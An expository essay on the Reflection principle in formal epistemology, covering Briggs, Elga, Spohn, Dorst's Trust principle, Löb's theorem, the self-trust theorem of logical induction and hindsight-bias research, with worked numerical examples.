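Philosophers dispute whether the traveller should lose confidence when she arrives. On the time-slice view she should, because her only evidence will be memories that she would have had either way. Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees. Suppose that before she enters the city, she can choose how her credence about her route will change at the gate, and she wants it to be as accurate as possible. She knows that nothing surprising will happen there. Schwarz thinks she should obviously plan to stay confident. On the squared measure of inaccuracy, a credence of 1 in the true route scores 0, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. An earlier blog post, *What if I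 went by the Sea?*, also holds that she should stay confident, even though the sea route would have left her with the same evidence. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) defends the more general claim that rational belief need not be proportional to the evidence.

If Schwarz is right, the traveller can satisfy Reflection by planning to stay certain and expecting to keep to the plan. If she expects to start doubting anyway, Reflection gives the wrong answer for her, whether or not the doubt will be reasonable.

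### Two conditions for deference

Briggs proposes a repaired principle, Qualified Reflection. It keeps van Fraassen's formula, but a person has to satisfy it only if she is now certain that she will conditionalize on whatever she learns, at least as far as A is concerned, and that whatever she takes herself to have learned will be true.

The man who will take LSQ can't be certain both that he will conditionalize and that his evidence will be true. If the drug directly makes him confident that he can fly, he won't have become confident by conditionalizing. If it gives him false evidence, such as a vivid memory of having flown, he may reason well from something that never happened. The diner and the traveller both expect to become less sure of something they are now certain of, which never happens to someone who conditionalizes.

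Other philosophers had suggested similar limits less formally. Ned Hall required that people expect to receive true evidence and respond to it rationally. Simon Evnine required that they know their beliefs will improve, and Elga required that they trust both their future memory and their future judgment. Briggs's version can be proved, and the previous section gave the proof for the fan who was sure of learning only from match results.

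Hardly anyone is certain of both things, and Qualified Reflection gives no guidance to a person with the slightest suspicion that she will slip up. Briggs makes it a little more useful by applying it to one later credence at a time. Someone might be sure that a later credence of 0.45 in a hard-to-verify scientific hypothesis would come from good evidence, but suspect that a credence of 1 would come from a mistake. She should then defer to the 0.45 and not to the 1. Elga similarly trusts a forecaster who is confident of snow, but would conclude that the forecaster was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants.

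### Correcting for expected error

For everyone else, Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D

D is how far a person expects r to exceed the credence her later evidence will support. D is negative if she expects r to be too low.

Briggs applies the formula to a variation on Maher's persuasive magician, Persi. You are 90% confident that Persi knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will be certain he is right, whatever he says. Suppose you will become certain of heads. In 100 cases like this, Persi knows the answer in 90, guesses correctly in five and guesses wrongly in five. His word therefore supports a credence of 0.95 in heads, but your credence will be 1. So D = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and your credence in heads, supposing that you will become certain of it, should be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

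In a second version, Persi speaks faster when he is guessing, and you will believe him even if you notice. Among the cases in which you become certain of heads, he speaks slowly in 90% and quickly in 10%. Slow speech supports a credence of 1, so your certainty is not excessive. Quick speech supports only 0.5, so your certainty is too high by 0.5. The average excess is

D = 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05

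The answer is again 0.95. In one version you are sure to make a small mistake, and in the other you will probably make none but might make a large one.

In general, D is a weighted average over everything a person might learn:

D = the sum, over each B, of Cr0(B | Cr1(A) = r) × [r − Cr0(A | B and Cr1(A) = r)]

Here each B is something she might learn. The term in square brackets is how far r exceeds the credence that B supports, and its weight is the chance that she will have learned B if her credence turns out to be r.

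In the drug case, D depends heavily on what else could cause the later credence. If the man thinks only LSQ could make him 99% confident that he can fly, then D is 0.99 minus his present credence, and the prediction does not change his credence. Briggs also considers a case where some evidence could justify the belief, such as God descending from the clouds and announcing that the man can fly. Suppose the man gives this announcement a one in a thousand chance of happening. The announcement would support a credence of 0.99, and anything else he might learn would support only 0.001. If he takes the drug, he will believe he has heard the announcement whether or not it happened.

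If he thinks there is a 50% chance that he will take LSQ, D is about 0.987, and his credence that he can fly, given that he will be 99% confident of it, should be only about 0.003. If he thinks the drug is as unlikely as the announcement, D is about 0.49 and the same conditional credence should be about 0.50. He should give the same later opinion much more weight when he has little reason to expect the drug.

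### The small-town scientist

Briggs's version of an example from Bovens is harder. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists justifiably come to doubt such discoveries within three months, so she suspects that her credence in the hypothesis will soon be about 0.01. Reflection requires her to lower her credence now, but it seems wrong to give up a hypothesis because of evidence she only expects to see.

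Unlike the people in the earlier cases, she doesn't expect to forget anything or take a drug, and she thinks she will respond correctly to true evidence. She therefore meets both of Briggs's conditions, and Briggs accepts that she has to defer to her later opinion.

Some arithmetic makes this easier to accept. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her credence will fall to 0.01. Even if she is sure that it will otherwise rise to 1, her expected future credence is

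0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.208

So her present credence should be at most about 0.21. If she wants to keep a credence of 0.90, she must think there is at most about a 10% chance that good evidence will lower it to 0.01.

She does have evidence against her hypothesis now, because evidence as impressive as hers has usually misled other small-town scientists. Similarly, a patient whose doctor urgently calls her in to discuss a test result already has a reason to worry, even though she hasn't seen the result. Briggs adds that Reflection doesn't determine how much weight the scientist should give to the other scientists' record, since she may have grounds for thinking her work is better than most. But if she concludes from the record that she will probably come to doubt the hypothesis for good reasons, her present credence has to fall too.

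The scientist may worry that true evidence will mislead her, as it can mislead even a good reasoner. Her later credence of 0.01 already allows for this, because it leaves a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true despite everything she will have learned. She would have reason to defer less only if she expected to be misled more often than that. For example, she might know that a persuasive rival will talk her out of true hypotheses as easily as false ones. Briggs treats such a case like the magician's, by correcting for the expected error.

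Briggs also grants that scientists may have practical reasons to believe more than their evidence supports. A career in science may require confidence, and science may advance faster if some people believe in long shots. These reasons do not make the hypothesis any more probable, and the scientist could keep testing it with a credence of 0.21.

### A university that changes its students' standards

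The remaining example is Briggs's own. An agnostic is thinking about doing a PhD at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief (roughly, they think people may choose what to believe). She expects that studying there would make her believe in God. She doesn't think that enrolling would be evidence that God exists, so Reflection seems to give the wrong result again.

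Briggs thinks the answer depends on what the student expects the university to do to her. If it would ruin her standards, she should discount her later belief as she would the effects of a drug. If she is bad at noticing evidence that bears on religion, and the university would teach her to respond to a kind of evidence that comes through feeling, then studying there would be an education and she should defer. Briggs makes an exception if the university would give her good reason to doubt conditionalization, since the account assumes that rule. If the university would teach her both to notice new evidence and to overvalue it, she should defer in part, as with the magician.

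Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.50 that God exists, and thinks that if she enrolled at a certain university, there would be a 90% chance of her credence reaching 0.90. If she considered the university purely educational, her credence should already be at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, whether or not she enrols, because enrolling has nothing to do with whether God exists. She would have a reason to believe now, even without the training, because good training would probably convince her.

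So if she remains at 0.50, she must think the university would mislead her to some extent. Her credence on the supposition that she will enrol and reach 0.90 can be at most 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56, because otherwise her overall credence would exceed 0.50. D must therefore be at least 0.34, a correction so large that she can't consistently remain agnostic while calling the university's influence mostly educational.

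### How useful the formula is

Briggs openly grants that Distorted Reflection is just a consequence of the laws of probability. The weighted average that defines D simplifies to

D = r − Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r)

If we put this back into the formula, the formula requires only that a person's credence on the supposition equal itself. Anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability meets this requirement, however foolishly she treats her future opinions. For example, someone who trusts LSQ completely can meet it by setting D to zero.

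Briggs compares the formula to Bayes' theorem, which also follows from the laws of probability and is still useful because it breaks a hard question into easier ones. The comparison is fair for the magician, because it is hard to judge directly how far to trust a certainty that somebody else will produce in you, but easy to work out how often Persi knows the answer and how often he guesses correctly. The formula helps much less with the university. To calculate D, the agnostic has to know how much her new evidence would really support belief in God, which is what she and her future professors disagree about.

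The formula does have one consequence that a person can check without settling such disagreements. If we average D over all the credences she might later have, weighted by their chances, then

average D = expected future credence − present credence

Suppose the man who worries about untreatable infections has a present credence of 0.20 and an expected future credence of 0.30. If his credences are coherent, he must expect his later credence to be too high by 0.10 on average. He may have a good reason to expect this, such as reading a newspaper that exaggerates. If he can't find one, he has to change his present credence, his prediction or his opinion of his future judgment, but the formula doesn't determine which.

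Van Fraassen wanted a constraint beyond the laws of probability, and neither of Briggs's principles adds one. They require only that people's current beliefs be consistent with what they expect to believe and how reliable they expect to be.

### Errors that cancel out

Some people who expect to make mistakes should still obey Reflection. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a reasoner called Rational Joe, who avoids obvious blunders and corrects any error he notices. He knows that he may later overestimate the strength of his evidence, but he thinks he is just as likely to underestimate it by the same amount. Green and Hitchcock conclude that Reflection describes Joe correctly, and they defend it as a norm that allows exceptions.

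Briggs objects that most people know of faults in themselves that they can't correct, so they shouldn't copy Joe. Joe's D is zero because its positive and negative terms cancel. He obeys Reflection because he doesn't know which way he will go wrong, and he has no special confidence in his future judgment. Briggs calls this "something of a lucky evidential coincidence".

The coincidence has to be greater than it first appears, because Joe's errors must cancel out for each credence he might end up with, not just overall. Suppose his evidence on some question will support a credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. Suppose also that he will misjudge that credence by 0.2, and is equally likely to go too high or too low.

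| Joe's later credence | Chance | Average credence his evidence supports | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 12.5% | 0.7 | +0.2 |

Even a person whose errors are unbiased should sometimes not defer to his later opinion. For example, his evidence might support a credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely, and he might always misjudge it by 0.2, equally often in either direction. His expected future credence is then 0.5, the same as his present one. If he ends up at 0.5, his evidence is equally likely to support 0.3 and 0.7, so he should defer to that credence, as Reflection requires. But he can reach 0.7 only by overestimating evidence that supports 0.5, so he should lower that credence to 0.5. With unbiased errors, high credences tend to be too high and low ones too low,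 so such a person should often treat his more extreme future opinions as exaggerated.

### Experts and gurus

Elga deals with forgetting by distinguishing two kinds of deference. You treat a weather forecaster as an expert when you adopt her credence as it stands, which makes sense only if she has all the information you have. Suppose she gives a 5% chance of rain, but she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. If you trust her judgment, you should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%. Elga calls this treating her as a guru.

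The same applies to one's future self. In Elga's formula, P is a person's present set of credences, P′ is a set she might have later, and X is the information she has now and will then lack:

P(H | I will have P′) = P′(H | X)

The woman eating spaghetti will later have a credence of 0.10 that she ate it tonight. But her later self would be almost certain if she also had tonight's sights and smells as evidence, so she should be almost certain now.

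Other philosophers had suggested that Reflection should not apply when people expect to lose information. Elga thinks this gives up too much, because a forgetful future self may have learned other things. Suppose a juror has heard testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is innocent as if he is guilty. She finds out that by the end of the trial she will have forgotten this witness, and the other evidence will have brought her credence in his guilt to 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If the forgotten testimony is independent of the rest, she can account for it by dividing the odds by four. This makes them even, so her credence should be 0.50. Qualified Reflection would not apply to her, because she doesn't expect to conditionalize. Under Distorted Reflection, D would be 0.30, but she would need a calculation like Elga's to find it.

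People can also lose information without forgetting any particular fact. In another of Elga's examples, a woman is waiting for a train. She is 50% confident that it will ever come, and certain that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. She has no watch, so after 55 minutes she will be unsure whether the hour is up, and the train's absence will begin to worry her. If her sense of time alone would leave her one-third confident that an hour had passed, her credence that the train will ever come will fall to 0.40. She can predict this drop, but that is no reason to lower her credence at the start. Elga proposes that she match the credence she would have after 55 minutes if she also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed, which would still be 0.50.

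Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. Usually, some opinions would make one doubt an advisor who held them, and people can't be certain of their ability to recognize good advisors.

### Deferring to the past as well as the future

When people expect to forget something or to become confused, Reflection doesn't hold, but their later selves might still do well to consult their earlier ones. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, following an idea of Michael Titelbaum's, has proposed a principle for this. Van Fraassen's principle is forward-looking and applies when the later opinion is the better one. Spohn adds a backward-looking principle for cases in which it is worse:

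Cr1(A | my earlier credences were Cr0) = Cr0(A)

Years after the spaghetti dinner, the woman may find a note showing that she was certain then that she was eating spaghetti. If she considers her earlier self better placed to know, she should become certain again. The engineer who has forgotten her bridge calculations should likewise return to her old credence of 0.95, if forgetting them is the only important change since then. Spohn's "full reflection principle" covers both past and future opinions. Under this principle, a person should defer to whichever of two opinions she considers superior, regardless of which one she holds now. If she expects her later opinion to be inferior, predicting it should not affect her present opinion.

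The backward principle also has a version that uses averages. Suppose a man has forgotten the day of his dentist appointment. He is 70% confident that yesterday he was certain it was on Tuesday, and 30% confident that he was certain it was on Wednesday. If he trusts what he believed yesterday, he should now be 70% confident that it is on Tuesday. It would be incoherent for him to bet on Wednesday while thinking that yesterday he was probably sure it was Tuesday.

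Spohn lets people judge for themselves which opinion is superior, but thinks that every change must be either for the better or for the worse. A person who thought a change was neither would find it arbitrary, and she should reject arbitrary changes of opinion. This is less convincing when a change is partly good and partly bad. Persi gives you useful information but also makes you overconfident, so you should accept neither your original credence of 0.5 nor your later credence of 1. Spohn would divide such a change into steps. Your opinion improves when Persi's report takes it from 0.5 to 0.95, and gets worse when his eloquence takes it from 0.95 to 1. But you can divide the change this way only after you have worked out that your credence should be 0.95, so the division doesn't help you find the right credence.

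Spohn does not solve the case of someone who will forget one thing and then learn another. She can neither simply trust the opinion she will end up with nor ignore it. She needs to know what she would believe if she learned the second thing without forgetting the first. Elga's guru principle seems to provide this in simple cases like the juror's, where the person can say exactly what she will forget and how it bears on the question.

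Hedden sees no need for special principles about one's past and future selves, since people should defer to anyone they take to be an expert. Spohn replies that most other people are just differently informed, not better or worse informed, and that it is hard to say what to do with their opinions. A person can compare herself with her earlier self more easily, because she can often trace what she has since learned and forgotten. Hedden's approach would make comparisons with other people easy too if his Uniqueness thesis were true, since all that would matter is who had more evidence, but Spohn thinks nobody has shown that the thesis is true.

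Spohn finds that the forward and backward principles, which look symmetrical, differ when applied to people's opinions about their own opinions. If people always know their present credences, and the forward principle covers opinions about credences, then someone whose opinions have only improved must know exactly what her earlier credences were. Spohn thinks this strong requirement is defensible, because a person who is unsure of her earlier credences has forgotten something, so not every change in her opinions was an improvement.

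The corresponding result for the backward principle is absurd. Suppose a woman's judgment is worse at midnight, after several drinks, than it was at six. At midnight she is certain that her credence in being able to drive home safely is 0.9. If she should defer to her six o'clock self about this, then that self must also have been certain that it would be 0.9. She would have had to know before the party exactly how confident each number of drinks would make her. Her earlier self was the better judge of whether she could drive, but it is a mistake to defer to that self on every subject, because at midnight she is the better judge of how confident she feels. Spohn therefore does not apply the backward principle to a person's opinions about her own present credences.

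## Trusting later reasoning that cannot be worked out in advance

To use Elga's guru principle, a person has to know what she would believe if she had certain information. The proof that an ideal reasoner satisfies Reflection similarly relies on the reasoner knowing beforehand what every possible piece of evidence would support. People often don't know this. A doctor can have all of a patient's test results and still be unsure how worried to be.

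People also change their minds just by thinking more. Someone who wonders whether 2,021 is a prime number can find out by calculation (it is 43 × 47). Conditionalization has no step for this kind of discovery. The laws of probability require her to be certain of the answer from the start, because it is a truth of arithmetic.

### Being unsure what the evidence supports

In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) describes three engineers who have the same complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois has a credence of 0.5 that it is, Mil has 0.7 and Hiedi has 0.9. They know that at least one of them has responded to the evidence correctly. They disagree only about the plane's controls. Hiedi is sure the controls handle smoothly, and Lois is sure they don't. Mil leans towards Lois's view, but she knows that Hiedi is more of an expert, and she suspects that the evidence may not settle the question.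 She is therefore unsure whether the evidence supports a credence of 0.7. Dorst thinks she may be perfectly rational.

So far, Reflection has been about the credence a person will have later. We can also apply it to the credence that her evidence supports, which we can call the right credence:

Cr(A | the right credence in A is r) = r

It seems obvious that if an expert tells Mil that 0.7 was right, she should be 0.7 confident that the plane is safe. But suppose she has the credences in this table, which fit the figures Dorst gives.

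| Right credence that the plane is safe | Mil's credence that this is the right one | Her credence that the plane is safe, supposing it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Lois's) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 (Mil's) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 (Hiedi's) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Her overall credence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.70. If she learns that 0.7 was the correct response, though, she has new evidence and should move to 0.6. She reached 0.7 partly by deferring to Hiedi's expertise, and she has now learned that Hiedi was wrong in this case.

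The conflict with Reflection is general. Dorst cites Dov Samet's 1997 theorem, which implies that Reflection in this form rules out rational uncertainty about what one's evidence supports. Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, gives a short proof for a version of Reflection that concerns a person's whole set of credences. Let C be a complete set of credences. One's credence that C is the right set, supposing that it is, must be 1. Under Reflection, it must also equal the credence that C itself assigns to that claim. So any set of credences that might be right must assign credence 1 to the claim that it is right. Mil's set does not, because it includes a credence of only 0.4 that her response was correct.

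Waiting for better evidence doesn't remove the problem. If Mil might still be reasonably unsure tomorrow what tomorrow's evidence supports, the same argument applies to her credences then.

### New Reflection and the unmarked clock

Elga proposed a repair in 2013. When people learn that a certain set of credences is right, they learn something that those credences may not have taken into account. They should therefore add this information before they defer:

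Cr(A | C is the right set) = C(A | C is the right set)

Elga called this the New Rational Reflection principle, which Dorst shortens to New Reflection. It works like the guru principle, with "C is the right set" as the missing information. It gives the correct result for Mil, because both sides equal 0.6 when C is her own set of credences.

Dorst accepts New Reflection but thinks it permits too much. In the example, you glimpse a clock with no numerals, whose hour hand points at random to one of the twelve positions. If the hand is at 2, your evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in each of 1, 2 and 3, and the same pattern holds around the dial.

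Wherever the hand is, your evidence about whether it is at an odd number favours the wrong answer, and you can work this out before you look. When the hand is at 2, your credence that it is at an odd number should be 2/3, because 1 and 3 are odd, but the claim is false. When the hand is at 3, your credence should be 1/3, but the claim is true. If someone offered you even bets on odd and on even, you would know that betting in line with your evidence was sure to lose.

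Yet the case satisfies New Reflection. If you learn that the right credences are 1/3 each for 1, 2 and 3, you can infer that the hand is at 2. Someone who started with those credences and learned that they were right would infer the same thing. So the two sides of the formula are equal, even though the evidence is misleading about whether the number is odd.

### Dorst's trust principle

Dorst's alternative starts from the thought that what the evidence supports is likely to be true. In its simplest form, the principle is

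Cr(A | the right credence in A is at least t) ≥ t

The full principle, which Dorst calls Trust, requires the same thing on any further supposition B:

Cr(A | B, and the right credence in A given B is at least t) ≥ t

The right credence can be the one that a person's present evidence supports or the one that better evidence will support later. Applied to not-A, the principle also implies that, supposing the right credence in A is at most t, one's own credence in A should be at most t.

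Mil satisfies both rules. If she learns that the right credence is at least 0.7, she can rule out Lois's answer, and her credence becomes (0.24 + 0.36) / 0.8 = 0.75. If she learns instead that it is at most 0.7, she can rule out Hiedi's, and her credence becomes (0.10 + 0.24) / 0.6, or about 0.57. The two rules together do not force her to 0.7 if she learns both things, because each rule covers only what she should think on learning one of them alone. If she has already moved to 0.57 and then learns that the right credence is also at least 0.7, she should move to 0.6.

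The clock case violates Trust. If the right credence in "odd" is at least 2/3, the hand must be at an even number, so on that supposition your credence in "odd" should be 0.

Dorst also has an argument that Trust is exactly as strong as it should be. In the models Dorst uses, a person satisfies Trust if and only if, in every decision, she expects to do at least as well by acting on the right credences, whatever they are, as by choosing any particular option now. Suppose Mil gains 3 points if she lets the plane fly and it is safe, loses 7 if it is unsafe, and gets nothing if she grounds it. At 0.7 she expects 0 points either way. If she could act on the right credence, she would fly the plane at 0.9, ground it at 0.5, and be indifferent at 0.7. Flying only at 0.9 has an expected gain of

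0.4 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7) = 0.8

Even if she also flew the plane when the right credence was 0.7, she would still expect to gain 0.4, so she has a reason to keep studying the evidence. But in the clock case, you would pay to avoid betting in line with your evidence.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, extend the idea to all experts, including those who are not certain that they deserve deference. On their account, deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions rather than one's own. They show that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, and that it is weaker than Reflection but stronger than New Reflection.

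Some philosophers reject any principle of this kind. Timothy Williamson, who invented the clock example, thinks people can sometimes reasonably expect their evidence to mislead them. Dorst replies with a different description of the clock, in which you first form a best guess about the hand's position and then judge how far off it might be. You may be unsure about either step, so the hand's true position no longer fixes exactly what your evidence supports, and the strange result about odd numbers disappears.

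This is a more realistic account of glancing at a clock, but it doesn't prove that no evidence could behave as Williamson describes. If a person's evidence is whatever she knows, as Williamson holds, then Trust also has the controversial consequence that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. Williamson rejects this consequence, while Dorst counts it in favour of Trust.

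According to Trust, if the man who worries about infections learned that next year's evidence would support a credence of at least 0.30, he should have a credence of at least 0.30 now. But if he learned only that he would be that worried next year, he would still have to ask whether the evidence would justify that worry.

### Löb's theorem

Trust still assumes that people's credences obey the laws of probability, so it doesn't cover someone who has yet to work out whether 2,021 is prime. One might try to rely on proof instead. Suppose a mathematician accepts only what she can prove in some fixed system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. To trust her future work, she would want to prove today, for every sentence S, that if S is provable in her system, then S is true. She can at least state this in the system, because numbers can encode sentences and proofs,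 which makes "S is provable" a claim about numbers.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A reasoner using the system therefore can't prove that statement for every sentence S, unless the system is inconsistent.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, since it can check the proof. L and the fact that L is provable together imply S. So if L is provable, S is provable too, and the mathematician can carry out this reasoning inside the system. She has also assumed that the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", so she can conclude that if L is provable, then S is true. This is what L amounts to, so she has proved L. L is therefore provable, which means that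 S is true.

A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. In general, the mathematician can't prove that her proofs of a statement would be trustworthy unless she can already prove the statement, in which case she doesn't need the reassurance.

Every theorem of her system may still be true, and she could prove this with stronger axioms, but the same limit would then apply to the stronger system. Her position resembles that of someone who wants to obey Reflection for future certainties but can't do so in general without contradicting herself.

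### A market in mathematical claims

Mathematicians usually trust their future reasoning without a proof that it is sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows that a computer program can do something similar if it uses probabilities instead of proofs. The algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day, while a separate process slowly publishes proved theorems.

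"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means that traders can buy or sell a share for 75 cents. A trader is a rule for placing orders based on the prices up to the current day. It is efficiently computable if a computer can work out its orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

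A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. At each stage, the possible losses and gains are those consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount until someone publishes the proof, and makes 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents a share, and the published theorems show that at least one of them is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

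A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. This condition is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against you, which you could satisfy only if you knew all of mathematics. It requires only that no quick method of finding mistakes in your prices can keep making money forever.

The algorithm that meets this demand pools more traders each day, each with a limited budget, and then looks for prices at which the pool can gain at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar on day n, so its total gain never exceeds $1. The orders depend on the prices, and the prices depend on the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this circularity by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that would buy at a low price and sell at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

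### The self-trust theorem

Sentences in the formal language can describe the market's own future prices, so today's prices give estimates of later ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, today's price for a sentence approaches the market's current estimate of that sentence's price on a chosen later day. This corresponds to the rule that a person's credence should equal her expected future credence. A simple trade shows why the result should hold.

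Suppose a share costs 60 cents today and the market's estimate of next month's price is 70 cents. A trader can buy the share for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays whatever the share costs next month. Next month, the trader sells the share, uses the money to pay out the contract, and keeps 10 cents regardless of the share's price. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this without limit.

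Their self-trust theorem is closer to Reflection itself:

Eₙ("1(φₙ) · Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ("Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)")

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of the present day |
| φₙ | The nth sentence in a list that a computer can write out efficiently |
| f(n) | A day later than n, given by a rule f that a computer can work out in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of f(n) |
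| P_f(n)(φₙ) | The price, or probability, of φₙ on that later day |
| pₙ | A threshold probability, which may depend continuously on prices up to day n |
| δₙ | A positive fraction, from another efficiently computable list |
| Ind_δₙ(x > pₙ) | 0 if x is at or below pₙ, 1 if x is above pₙ + δₙ, and (x − pₙ)/δₙ in between |
| 1(φₙ) | 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false |
| Eₙ("…") | The market's expected value, on day n, for the quantity in quotation marks |
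| ≳ₙ | At least, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to nothing as n grows |

The expectation on the right is roughly the present probability that the later price will be above the threshold. The expectation on the left is roughly the present probability that the later price will be above the threshold and the sentence is true. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the market gives a 10% chance that the later price will exceed it. The present probability that the price will exceed it and the sentence is true should then be at least about 0.095. Dividing by 0.10 gives a conditional probability of at least about 0.95. Informally, the present probability of the sentence, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least about p.

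This has the same form as Dorst's trust principle, with "at least" where Reflection has "exactly". It also avoids the obstacle that Löb found, because it replaces "provable" with "will have a high probability" and "true" with "probably true".

The theorem uses a gradual threshold because of sentences like the liar paradox. Let φₙ be a sentence that amounts to "on day f(n), this sentence's price will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false. So on the supposition that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, its present probability should be about 0, and a logical inductor does come to assign it about 0. Reflection would require 0.5, so this is a counterexample to Reflection that involves no drugs, forgetting or bad reasoning. The theorem would fail for the same reason if its threshold were sharp. Because the threshold is gradual, the theorem only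 has to cover suppositions such as "the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents". On that supposition, the present probability is roughly 0.5, since the later price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be below.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. We could replace the algorithm's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still count as a logical inductor. So the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular sentence on any particular day. It also holds trivially if the chance that the later price exceeds the threshold approaches zero, because both sides then approach zero.

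There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to approach $1. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence, a day after which its price would always be above 99 cents if the sentence was provable, and could do the same for every other threshold below $1. We could then use the program to decide whether any sentence was provable, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1 and so would eventually be below one of these thresholds after the named day. But no program can decide provability for systems like Peano arithmetic, so this one can't exist. The algorithm that sets the prices is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues mention its "abysmal runtime".

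Still, the result shows that a reasoner can, in principle, trust its later conclusions without being able to work them out in advance and without contradicting itself. But its later self is the same program with more time and more theorems, and it never gets tired or is swayed by someone persuasive. A person who plans to think about a problem for another month can't count on that. To decide how far to trust the opinion she will reach, she needs to know how often her longer reflections have improved on her first impressions.

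### Credences that are ranges

All of these principles treat a credence as a single number, but some philosophers think that people with little evidence should have a range of credences instead, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Roger White objected in 2010 that people with ranges violate Reflection even when they expect to learn rationally. In Molinari's version of White's example, your credence in some claim is a range from 0.4 to 0.6, and Jack knows whether the claim is true. He paints over both sides of a fair coin and writes the claim on one and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. Before he tosses it, your credence in heads is 0.5. If the claim lands face up, the coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads spreads out to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The same happens if the negation lands face up, so you know beforehand that you will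 have this range, even though your credence now is exactly 0.5. Molinari replies that a range for one claim is only part of an opinion. In one outcome you will think the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and in the other if and only if it is false, so your complete opinions differ although the range for heads is the same. Molinari proves that if you are certain to conditionalize, you will satisfy a version of Reflection that applies to your complete later opinions. For a single claim, you can count only on a weaker rule from Sarah Moss, which requires your present credence to lie within the later range, as 0.5 does here. Even this rule can fail if the range has gaps, such as when it contains 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing in between. Molinari's results also assume that the opinions you defer to include certainty about what those opinions are, so the results don't help someone like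 Mil, who is unsure which credences are right.

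## How well people know their past opinions and predict their future ones

Whether people's credences are exact numbers or ranges, they can follow the principles for deferring to their earlier and later selves only if they know some facts about those selves. The diary's owner knows what she used to think because she wrote it down, but most people rely on memory for their past opinions and guesswork for their future ones.

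### Remembering earlier forecasts

In February 1972, just before President Nixon visited China, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same for his trip to the Soviet Union that May. Two weeks to several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened. Each of the five groups that finished the study had 23 to 41 members.

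Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) report in *I Knew It Would Happen* that about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Only 57% tended to make the opposite error, remembering too low a probability for events that had not happened, and that result could easily be chance.

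The distortion could be large. For events the students thought had happened, they typically remembered an original estimate of 20% as about 61%, and one of 60% as about 76%. For events they thought had not happened, they remembered 60% as about 45%, while 20% hardly changed. These figures come from lines fitted to the groups' typical answers, so they don't describe any one student's memory. Random forgetting would also pull extreme estimates towards the middle, but it would do so whether or not the events had happened.

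Misremembering past estimates can mislead anyone who judges her reliability from memory. Suppose a woman gave 60% to two events, and only one of them happened. Her average squared distance from the truth was (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26. If she remembers giving 76% to the event that happened and 45% to the one that didn't, she will calculate an average of about 0.13 and think her forecasts were about half as inaccurate as they were.

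The effect, known as hindsight bias, also occurs outside political forecasting. Blank and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which Fischhoff found similar distortions in people's memory of how confident they had been about factual questions, such as whether the story of Aladdin came from Persia or China.

### Noticing a change of mind

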